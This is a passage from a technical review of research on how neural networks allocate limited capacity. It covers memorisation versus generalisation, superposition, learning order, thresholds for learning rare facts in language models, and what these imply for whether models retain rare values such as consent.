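Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explained the same switch with a measure of complexity that depends on the network. This measure, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It is roughly the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses. Researchers estimate it by making small changes to the parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. If many such changes barely raise the loss, $\lambda$ is low.

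For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the log odds of memorising are approximately

$$n\,(\ell_G - \ell_M) - (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\log n$$

where $\ell_G$ and $\ell_M$ are the losses of the two solutions. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises $\lambda$ by 50, it wins after about 55,000 examples. If it raises $\lambda$ by 100, it wins after about 117,000. The formula has no fitted exponents, but networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so Carroll and colleagues used it only to predict the general pattern.

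Carroll and colleagues trained regression transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Those trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorising, and those trained on at least 362 generalised. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks came close to the generalising solution before they memorised. As predicted, the estimated $\lambda$ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the generalising ones around where this transient generalisation began. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising above 32 tasks, and the researchers suspect that these networks had memorised only approximately. Since $\lambda$ can be estimated only for a trained network, it can't be used to forecast the switch from the data alone.

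In this theory, every network eventually memorises, yet networks trained on many tasks never left the generalising solution. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training, a declining ability to learn, or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues found some evidence that the cause was too little training. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their networks kept moving closer to both the memorising and the generalising predictor, but approached the memorising one faster. Raventós and colleagues had missed this because they measured only the distance to the generalising predictor.

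File size and $\lambda$ may be more closely related than they look. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that $\lambda \log n$ is the main part of the extra code length needed to describe a model and its data together. In the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, higher estimates of $\lambda$ generally went with lower compressibility. This supports treating $\lambda$ as a measure of stored information, even in models far larger than Carroll and colleagues' transformers.

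Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, find a pressure for simplicity on the model that a network infers from its prompt, not on the network's parameters. If a sequence is compressed by predicting each item from the items before it, the total code length is the sum of the prediction losses, which is the quantity that next-token training reduces. A learner keeps this sum low by fitting the sequence with a simple model that it can learn from few items. This helps explain why training produces good in-context learners, but not why they generalise before they memorise, because the memorising predictor has the lowest loss on the training tasks and therefore also gives the shortest code.

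### Explanations from data and learning dynamics

Cagnetta and Christensen predict the switch in the urn task without fitting any numbers. A list of $D$ urns with $m$ types of ball contains about $Dm$ numbers, and a learner has to estimate all of them from data before it can memorise. The counting rule belongs to a family of simple rules with only $m^2$ numbers, however many urns there are. With enough urns, a model therefore learns the counting rule first and memorises only once the training data contain more than about $Dm$ balls. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best training settings at each amount of data, and their transformers switched at the predicted points. The limited resource here is data, since the theory places no limit on the size of the network.

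The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of urns, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that the number of training steps grows faster. With 512 urns and eight types of ball, there are about 4,000 numbers to estimate, and a single batch in their experiment contained about 8,000 balls. Their networks had probably seen enough data to start memorising within the first few dozen steps, yet the 512-urn run lasted 10 million steps. So most of the delay must come from how slowly gradient descent finds the memorising solution. The formula includes this slowness through $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ but does not explain it.

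Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that, for regression, generalising is an unfinished form of memorising. They studied kernel machines, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. With more data, these models learn the average training task first, then a simple function close to the generalising solution, and finally more complicated terms that pull predictions towards particular training tasks. Their experiments used up to 50,000 samples, and they calculated the later stages from theory.

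Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on transformers. They kept the number of training tasks the same but removed the finer statistical patterns that distinguish the set of tasks from a normal distribution. This substantially delayed memorising. A table with the same number of tasks should compress to a similar size, so file size alone can't explain the delay. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could explain it only if the change also reduced the advantage in loss.

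*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides the strongest evidence that both learning dynamics and capacity matter. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained networks on sequences where each state depends on the previous one. They found four strategies, because a network can memorise or generalise using either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 processes memorised without first learning to generalise from pairs. Near that boundary, networks that differed only in their random starting point either learned to generalise early or never did.

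Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit roughly doubled the boundary. The network's design and the best solution stayed the same, so a theory based only on the best use of capacity would predict no change. The strategy that improved first received more of the later training.

Capacity seems to set a second boundary, extrapolated to about 7,000 processes, above which networks would never memorise. A simplified model supports the capacity explanation, because removing one layer from the part that turns a stored task into predictions lowered the model's boundary tenfold. Widening a network could therefore increase memorising in two ways, by making room for more tasks or by changing which strategy develops first.

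## Why networks favour simple and common features

A large network could represent thousands of features, which are properties of its input, such as whether a message is in French or whether a file belongs to a colleague. Trained networks tend to represent simple and common features more strongly than complex and rare ones. This may be the best use of limited capacity, or it may only be because networks learn simple and common features first.

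### Features that share dimensions

The activity of a layer with $m$ units is a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and networks often represent a feature as a direction in that space. At most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a layer can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap can cause interference, where a feature that is present makes absent features appear weakly active.

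Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse. Each feature of the input is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input $x$ into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a set of adjustable offsets, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the loss

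$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, so errors about important features count for more.

A network with two dimensions for five features kept more of them when each was present less often. When all five were always present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

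A calculation with two features and one dimension shows why rarity helps. Suppose the features are independent, feature 1 is present with probability $p_1$, and feature 2 with a small probability $p_2$. If the network drops feature 2, its expected loss is about $I_2p_2/3$, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages one third. If it stores the features in opposite directions, the ReLU removes the interference unless both are present, and the expected loss is $p_1p_2(I_1+I_2)/6$. Sharing is therefore better when

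$$p_1(I_1+I_2) < 2I_2$$

The probability $p_2$ has cancelled out because rarity reduces the benefit of keeping a feature and the harm from interference by the same proportion. If feature 1 is present half the time, sharing is worthwhile as long as an error about feature 2 counts at least a third as much as an error about feature 1. This holds whether feature 2 comes up once in a hundred tasks or once in ten thousand.

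The cancellation requires opposite directions. When many features share a few dimensions, as in the pentagon, some directions partly align, so each appearance of a common feature leaves a false trace of the rare one. This error doesn't shrink as the rare feature gets rarer. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a negative offset can remove small traces but also shrinks the true signal.

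Superposition lets a layer carry a rare feature such as consent with little added width, because other features can use the same dimensions when consent is not at issue. Recognising consent still takes parameters, however. Shi and colleagues review proofs that, for some families of tasks, a network must be wider to compute a set of features than to store the answers.

### How much capacity each feature gets

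*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats interference as the distortion that comes with extra capacity, which puts the trade-off in the terms of rate-distortion theory. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, had already worked out how a network should divide its dimensions. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

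$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature counts as using one dimension if it is at right angles to all the others, and zero if the network drops it. Three features spaced evenly around a plane use two thirds of a dimension each. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

In the best allocation, a little more capacity would lower the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would lower the loss at a rate below $\lambda$. It gets a whole dimension to itself if added capacity is still lowering the loss at a rate above $\lambda$ when the feature reaches one full dimension.

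Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a simple network that adds up squared inputs. A feature of importance $v_i$ shares dimensions when

$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda < v_i < \lambda$$

where $k$ is the feature's kurtosis, which is high if the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If $k$ is 3 or less, the network should keep each feature whole or drop it. For a feature that always has the same size when present, positive or negative, $k$ is one divided by the probability that it is present. Features present one time in ten should therefore share if their importance is between 22% and 100% of $\lambda$. For features present one time in a hundred, the range widens to between 2% and 100%. The calculation gives all features the same variance, so it isolates how rarity affects the cost of sharing.

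The researchers calculated which features a network should drop, share or keep whole, based on each feature's importance and rarity. These calculations also predicted what a range of trained two-layer networks did. This is the clearest example of resource-rational prediction, but it covers only networks whose features and importances the researchers set themselves.

The loss function affects which features a network represents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all the features about equally well, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 of them. The delivery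 robot's best choice changed in a similar way when the aim was to limit its worst mistake instead of its average loss. The task treated all 100 features alike, so the squared-error objective did not favour dropping any particular half. The random starting point and the path of training must have determined which features were dropped.

Holding features over time also uses up a network's limited capacity. Sharma and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, trained recurrent networks with a state of only two numbers to repeat their input after a delay. The best networks they analysed maintained five features with no delay, three with a one-step delay, two with a two-step delay, and one with any longer delay. These networks tended to keep a feature for the whole delay or not at all.

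### Weight decay and correlated features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied compression pressure separately from width. Their data had 1,000 independent features whose frequency fell in proportion to their rank, and their layers had 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, starting with the most frequent. Replacing weight decay with a term that pulled every feature's vector towards a length of one led the networks to represent nearly all the features. Common features then had longer vectors that overlapped less than those of rare features.

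Among networks of the same width, those that represented more features had a lower loss. Weight decay therefore removed rare features that the layer had room for and that would have improved performance. Removing them is optimal only if the weight penalty reflects something worth minimising, and designers who care only about the task would consider it a waste.

Released language models seem to keep rare tokens. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four model families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found the overlap they expected if every token in the vocabulary had its own direction. But Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the last layer. A concept such as consent would probably appear in earlier layers.

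Real features are rarely independent, and correlated features take less capacity to represent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. A network could use the presence of "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas", so the overlap between the directions representing the two words added information. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

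Storing $d$ words separately takes squared weights that sum to about $d$, while relying on the correlations between them takes only about $m$, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, that is fifty times less. Under pressure to keep its weights small, a network may reconstruct consent from whatever usually accompanies it. If colleagues mostly object when a file is in a personal folder, the network will use the folder to predict the objection, and it will be wrong about a colleague who objects to the use of a file in a public folder. Prieto and colleagues note that the reconstruction becomes less accurate when the correlations in new data differ from those in training.

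### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Standard test data come from the same source as the training data, so a cue that works in training also works on the test. Networks have recognised cows by the grass around them. One network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

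Geirhos and colleagues' simplest example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. During training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Either shape or position was enough to classify the training images. The network learned the positions and did no better than chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have learned this shortcut. The simplest rule for a network therefore depends on its design as well as on the task.

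Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what happens when two cues each predict the label perfectly. They made 100,000 images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and chose training sets of 4,900 in which two of these cues always went together. After training, they used linear probes to measure how well the network's activity revealed each cue. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the probes recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the probes recovered shape better than texture.

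The same order held in untrained networks, where colour was the easiest to recover and texture the hardest. Resource rationality can explain the preference, because one cue is enough and using the one that needs less capacity leaves more for other features. Learning dynamics also explain it, since training can use a cue sooner if the untrained network already represents it.

A second experiment tested whether a network would favour an easy cue over a more reliable hard one. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half the list contained an easy cue that a single layer could read. The other half contained a hard cue that required an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two values is true. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. In some cases, the easy cue suppressed the hard one despite being less reliable. Lack of capacity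 is an unlikely reason, because an XOR takes only a couple of hidden units. But the network had only 256 training examples, and with so few, a simple rule may be the better choice.

### Features that a network computes equally well

When two features predict the same label, they compete. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. They gave a four-layer network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new examples.

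In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

The layer carries one full bit about each feature, because both are yes-or-no facts that the network outputs without error. The easy feature accounts for more of the variation only because it moves the activity further. That difference still matters, because a smaller disturbance was enough to flip the network's output for the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which activity varied most, the easy feature survived intact and accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. They also trained new classifiers on the network's activity,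 using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Later training can therefore favour a shortcut over a weakly represented feature, even if the network has already learned that feature perfectly.

Common features also had an advantage in another experiment, where those present in half the examples explained more variation in the network's activity than equally difficult ones present in a tenth. Part of this gap arises because variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples containing the feature. If two features move the activity by the same distance, the one present in 10% of examples therefore produces only 36% as much variation as the one present in 50%.

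### Strong regularities come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived exactly how networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU learn. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as the ability to fly. The analysis splits the correlations between items and properties into separate regularities, each with a strength $s$. The difference between animals and plants is a stronger regularity than the difference between birds and fish because it accounts for more of the data.

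If learning starts at a tiny strength $\epsilon$, the time the network takes to learn a regularity to within $\epsilon$ is

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. With $\epsilon$ at one millionth, a regularity of strength 1 takes about 14 units and one of strength 0.1 takes about 115. Since correlations are averages over all the examples, a regularity that seldom appears is usually weak and comes late.

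A network with one layer of weights can compute the same functions, but it learns all the regularities at the same relative rate. Both networks reach the same solution, so an account of the best solution can't explain why only one of them learns in stages.

Optimal allocation and learning dynamics can lead to the same prediction. Suppose training stops when a wide two-layer network has learned the ten strongest regularities. With uncorrelated inputs and squared error, a network with ten hidden units should learn the same ten, so the partly trained large network and the fully trained small one would look the same.

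Gradient starvation is another explanation based on learning dynamics. Once one cue makes a network's answers confident and correct, little error remains to drive the learning of a second cue. With the usual loss for yes-or-no answers, the training signal from each example is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. If an easy cue raises the network's confidence in the right answer from 50% to 99%, the signal falls to a fiftieth of what it was. The office agent might learn from folder names which files it may share, and then have too little error left to learn about consent itself.

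Gradient starvation is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, in which two cues predicted the same label. It can't directly explain the bias that Lampinen and colleagues found, because getting the easy output right didn't reduce the error on the hard one.

### Teaching the hard feature first

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap between the features narrowed, although the final task was the same as before. The order in which networks learn features therefore affects the gap, even when performance is perfect in both cases.

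The order of learning did not account for the whole gap, since the easy feature still explained more variation. The researchers suspected that a network can encode a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, it might respond to particular combinations of the four inputs without having a simple direction for whether their sum is odd. They therefore counted all the variation due to any combination of those inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature explained slightly more variation.

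Other comparisons are also evidence against scarce capacity as the cause. Widening the network had little effect on the gap, which should have shrunk if scarce capacity were causing it, and deeper networks had larger gaps. Shi and colleagues describe related work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Several features could still end up on one neuron because the random starting weights happened to favour it, and some kinds of regularisation or noise then preserved the arrangement. A researcher who found such a neuron could easily mistake it for evidence that the network had no spare capacity.

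The simplest version of the learning-order account also fails, because learning order is only one influence among several and the network's design can reverse its effect. ResNets, image networks with connections that skip layers, learned colour first and shape last, but shape explained the most variation in images of single objects. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches units off, the hard feature ended slightly ahead.

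Teaching an agent about consent before everyday office tasks might therefore lead it to represent consent more strongly. But Lampinen and colleagues kept training the first feature after adding the second, so their result applies to an agent whose training still rewards attention to consent.

### Charging networks for what they use

These experiments mostly infer a shortage of resources from the size of the network. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* reports a more direct test, in which the training loss itself charges for three resources:

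$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_b\mathcal{L}_{\text{breadth}} + \lambda_d\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}} + \lambda_t\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$$

Each $\lambda$ sets how heavily a network is penalised for using a particular resource. The researchers trained over a thousand image-recognition networks that could use up to 48 channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern across an image), six layers and five repeated steps.

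The networks could make up for less time, breadth or depth by using more of the others. Raising the penalty on time from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy only from 88% to 85% when breadth and depth carried no penalty, but from 54% to 38% when both penalties were at their highest. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy, there were 32 that no other network beat on all three resources, and they used 7 to 40 channels, 2 to 6 layers and about 1 to 5 steps. Predicting what a network will look like therefore requires specifying the penalty on each resource.

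Depth had the clearest effect on which mistakes the networks made. Shallow networks made similar mistakes to one another, and these differed from the mistakes of deep networks. The penalty on breadth had a weaker effect, and the penalty on time had hardly any. Networks with a very high penalty on depth also relied on evidence scattered across the image, whereas less restricted networks focused on parts such as a dog's face. This difference shrank to a small trend among networks of equal accuracy. The researchers did not vary how common or important particular features were, so nobody yet knows whether a higher penalty on breadth would remove rare features before common ones.

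## How rare a fact can be and still be learned

If networks drop rare features because capacity is scarce, a network shouldn't learn facts below a certain frequency at all, and that frequency should be lower for larger networks. Researchers have tested this in language models using invented facts whose frequency and information content they know exactly.

### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts into short biographies, varying the wording each time, and mixed the biographies into ordinary web text. They trained language models on the mixture and tested recall by having them complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

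Recall rose sharply with the share of biographies in the training text. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when that share was 30% or less, and about 80% of the facts when it was 40%. The change was more gradual in models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies. Averaged over three random starting points, these models recalled 0.8% of the facts when the share was 25%, 7% at 30%, 40% at 40% and 58% at 45%. On a given mixture, recall also jumped with model size, staying near zero in the smaller models and climbing above 60% once models passed a certain size.

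Gu and colleagues tested whether models recalled less at smaller shares only because they saw each biography fewer times. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on a 20% mixture for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. At a 25% share, reaching 40% recall took more than twice as much training as an exponential curve fitted to larger shares predicted. If the models had only needed more exposures, training time should have grown roughly in proportion to rarity.

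### How many facts a model can hold

The smaller models should have had enough capacity to store the biographies. Each biography contains about 46 bits, so 320,000 of them contain about 15 million. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 70-million-parameter model can hold about 140 million bits, more than nine times what the biographies require.

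Other estimates vary with the data and the training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched widely for good training settings and showed their networks each fact up to 40,000 times. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but their smallest datasets. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could hold almost four times the information in the biographies.

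Capacity can still run out when there are enough facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen3-8B, a released language model, that trained only an adapter (a small set of added parameters) on unrelated invented facts. The adapter stored a few facts with little error, but errors rose towards chance as the number of facts grew. Larger adapters could store more facts before this happened.

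The biographies fell far short of such a limit. When they made up 80% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled 87% of the facts. It also had room for them when they made up 20%, so a capacity explanation works only if the web text was a better use of that room.

### What one more bit is worth

Gu and colleagues model a fully trained network as having the lowest average loss possible with $M$ bits of capacity. If a fact comes up in a fraction $f$ of the network's training predictions, storing one bit about it lowers the loss by one bit each time, and so lowers the average loss by $f$ bits.

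Web text contains many patterns, some far more useful than others. Larger models predict it better, but with diminishing returns. If a model with $M$ bits has a loss on web text of $C + A/M^{\alpha}$, then one more bit lowers that loss by $\alpha A/M^{\alpha+1}$. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the training text, web text makes up $1-r$, and the network should ignore the fact unless $f$ exceeds

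$$f^{\star} = (1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

This is like packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most per unit of weight. The biographies are all equally common, so they all become worth learning at nearly the same point, which explains the jump. A model trained only on biographies has no other data to store, so the amount it stores should rise in proportion to its capacity.

The observed jump was less sharp than this theory implies. If the 70-million-parameter model holds 140 million bits, and $\alpha$ has the value that Gu and colleagues measured for web text, the best solution stores no biographies at a 30% share and all of them at about 33%. The models recalled only 58% of the facts at a 45% share. Training that stops short of the best solution could make the jump more gradual.

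The theorem also suggests a way to teach a model more facts without enlarging it. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a dataset that was 20% biographies, with all 1.28 million included, and its recall was no better than guessing. When they randomly discarded 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, recall rose to 40%. When they discarded only 37.5%, each biography was still too rare, and recall was about 1%.

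Their second remedy was to restate facts compactly, so that each one appears more often in the same amount of text. They continued training a model on real Wikipedia biographies and added short entries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. When the entries were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts, although the total share of biographical text was unchanged.

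### Larger models learn rarer facts

The threshold $f^{\star}$ is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. Gu and colleagues measured $\alpha$ as 0.283 from how the loss on web text fell with model size, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. A model ten times larger should have a threshold about 19 times lower.

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies. For each model size, they found the threshold frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. The observed exponent relating this threshold to model size was 1.152, so a tenfold larger model had a threshold about 14 times lower. This is strong evidence for a resource-rational explanation, because they derived the predicted exponent without using any recall data, and it describes how the threshold changes with the resource budget, which here is model size.

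The experiments with equally common biographies fit the prediction less well. The threshold should have fallen eight- to tenfold between 70 million and 410 million parameters, but the shares at which recall jumped imply it fell only two- to fourfold. The larger models had four times as many biographies to learn in the same amount of training. At a 30% share, each biography appeared about 75 times in their training, compared with 300 times for the smaller models, so the larger models may have been further from the best solution.

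Released models show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, and used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages to estimate roughly how common each fact is in web text. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the minimum popularity a subject needed for reliable answers fell as models got larger, roughly following a power law. A line fitted to 30 models also predicted this threshold for models from another family, OLMo. These results support the form of the law but not its exponent, because page views are only a proxy and the slope varied between families.

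In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on obscure facts. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size ($R^2 = 0.91$). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though training methods had improved reasoning in small models. However, Li removed any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly, which makes accuracy appear to follow model size more closely than it does.

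In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether they were real. Model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy across 16 models. Accuracy rose smoothly, but individual facts could still have sharp thresholds, because each topic includes facts of many frequencies.

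### Rare lessons that common ones overwrite

Learning dynamics could also explain the threshold, because a small model may learn a rare fact briefly and then lose it as training on common material changes the same parameters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus small amounts of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and those models also succeeded on pairs they had not seen in training.

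Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear network with $N$ units, the best solution keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. In their analysis, updates from common tasks push out a rare feature whose utility is too low, so the network repeatedly learns and forgets it. In a wider network, the common tasks are already well learned and produce only weak updates, so the rare feature can survive until its next appearance. In this simple network, therefore, learning dynamics and the best use of capacity lead to the same threshold for keeping a feature.

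The two explanations make different predictions when rare examples arrive in bursts. Huang and colleagues gave some models one example of the comparison task in every batch and others 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The total number was the same, so a theory based only on frequency and capacity predicts no difference. Models trained with long gaps between bursts learned the task less well. In the linear networks, long gaps harmed narrow networks far more than wide ones. A model's size therefore affects both what is worth storing and how long the model can retain it without seeing more examples.

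The number of repetitions a model needs also varies. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which a few sequences were very common and most were rare. The networks memorised rarer sequences after fewer presentations, apparently because memorising became faster during training. In 12-layer networks, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. In larger networks, this pattern extended to rarer sequences.

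Ordinary training can also waste capacity. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that a model trained on more facts than it can hold recalls fewer than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. When they selected fewer facts and evened out their frequencies, a 110-million-parameter model memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset. A learner that already made the best use of its capacity would gain much less from these changes.

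### How far facts can stand in for values

Nobody can work out one invented person's birthplace from another's, so a model has to store each fact separately. But moral concepts recur across stories, laws, arguments and advice. A model that learns about autonomy from medical ethics can use some of the same information to predict text about schools or workplaces.

The reasoning behind the threshold extends to concepts. Suppose a concept takes $B$ bits to store, comes up in a fraction $f$ of predictions, and saves $s$ bits of loss each time. Its value per bit of storage is

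$$\frac{f s}{B}$$

Storing an isolated fact saves all of its bits whenever the fact comes up, so $s$ equals $B$ and the value per bit is $f$. A concept may take many bits to store and save only a few each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept of patient autonomy takes 10,000 bits, saves one bit each time and comes up in one prediction in 100,000. Its value per bit is then a tenth that of a fact that comes up once in 100 million predictions. But if a single concept of autonomy, with the same size and saving, covers patients, pupils and employees and comes up once in a thousand predictions, its value per bit is ten times that of the fact.

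Sharing can therefore determine whether a value is worth learning, but networks do not always share. Basareh and colleagues found that a smaller network was enough to store facts with a regular structure, such as relationships that hold in both directions. This advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports that when a model learned the same facts as both biographies and question-answer pairs, the two versions competed for capacity. A value that appears in many forms could also take up space for each form.

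General skills can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps when they mixed in examples of calculating the slope of a line or finding the largest of 30 numbers. On the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are vastly more possible lists than that, so it could not have memorised the answers. A small model can therefore fail to learn even a very widely applicable concept if it is too rare in training.

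Applying a value often requires particular facts as well as a general principle. For example, a model might learn a general concept of privacy but not what a particular community considers private. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved that rules and isolated facts compete when they share a limited information budget. They also considered random facts that are rare among many plausible falsehoods, where a model that retains $b$ bits per fact and accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the false ones. With three bits per fact, it would accept at least one false claim in eight. More capacity for general principles therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the exceptions.

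In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations in which Anthropic's Claude models answered subjective questions. They used Claude to label the values in each response and found 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, but three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or fewer than about 125 conversations. These rarer values included filial piety and national security.

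These frequencies can't be compared directly with the threshold for learning a fact, because they measure how often Claude expressed a value, not how often that value appeared in its training text. A value that few users ask about may be common in novels or religious writing. Many of the rare labels are also closely related. The researchers grouped all 3,307 into 266 clusters, and autonomy alone appeared in personal, team, patient and learner versions. The list includes only values that Claude expressed, so it can't show whether the models failed to learn others.

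Values that are rarely expressed can still be important. Claude strongly resisted a user's values in only 3% of conversations, often when the user wanted harmful content, but in those conversations it tended to state ethical principles such as preventing harm explicitly. The threshold theorem gives such cases no extra weight because it concerns only prediction.

Large models probably run little risk of losing a widely discussed value in pretraining. If the observed exponent held, a model with 410 billion parameters would have a threshold almost 3,000 times lower than one with 410 million. Local norms and unusual exceptions are more like the biographies, because they appear in little text and share less with other concepts. Consent may be too, if the relevant rule is specific to one office. Fine-tuning could still weaken a value the model learned in pretraining, since the threshold depends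 on the mix of data and fine-tuning replaces that mix.

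## Which goals trained systems take up

A goal representation is whatever inside a system determines which outcomes it pursues, including in situations unlike its training. Training rewards what a system does, so two goals that lead to the same actions earn the same reward. Suppose an office agent's training never includes a task where someone's consent is in question. The agent then earns the same reward whether it aims only to finish tasks or to finish them with everyone's agreement. Some researchers have argued that limits on storage or computing time would favour one such goal over another. If so, resource rationality could predict an agent's goals as well as the features it represents.

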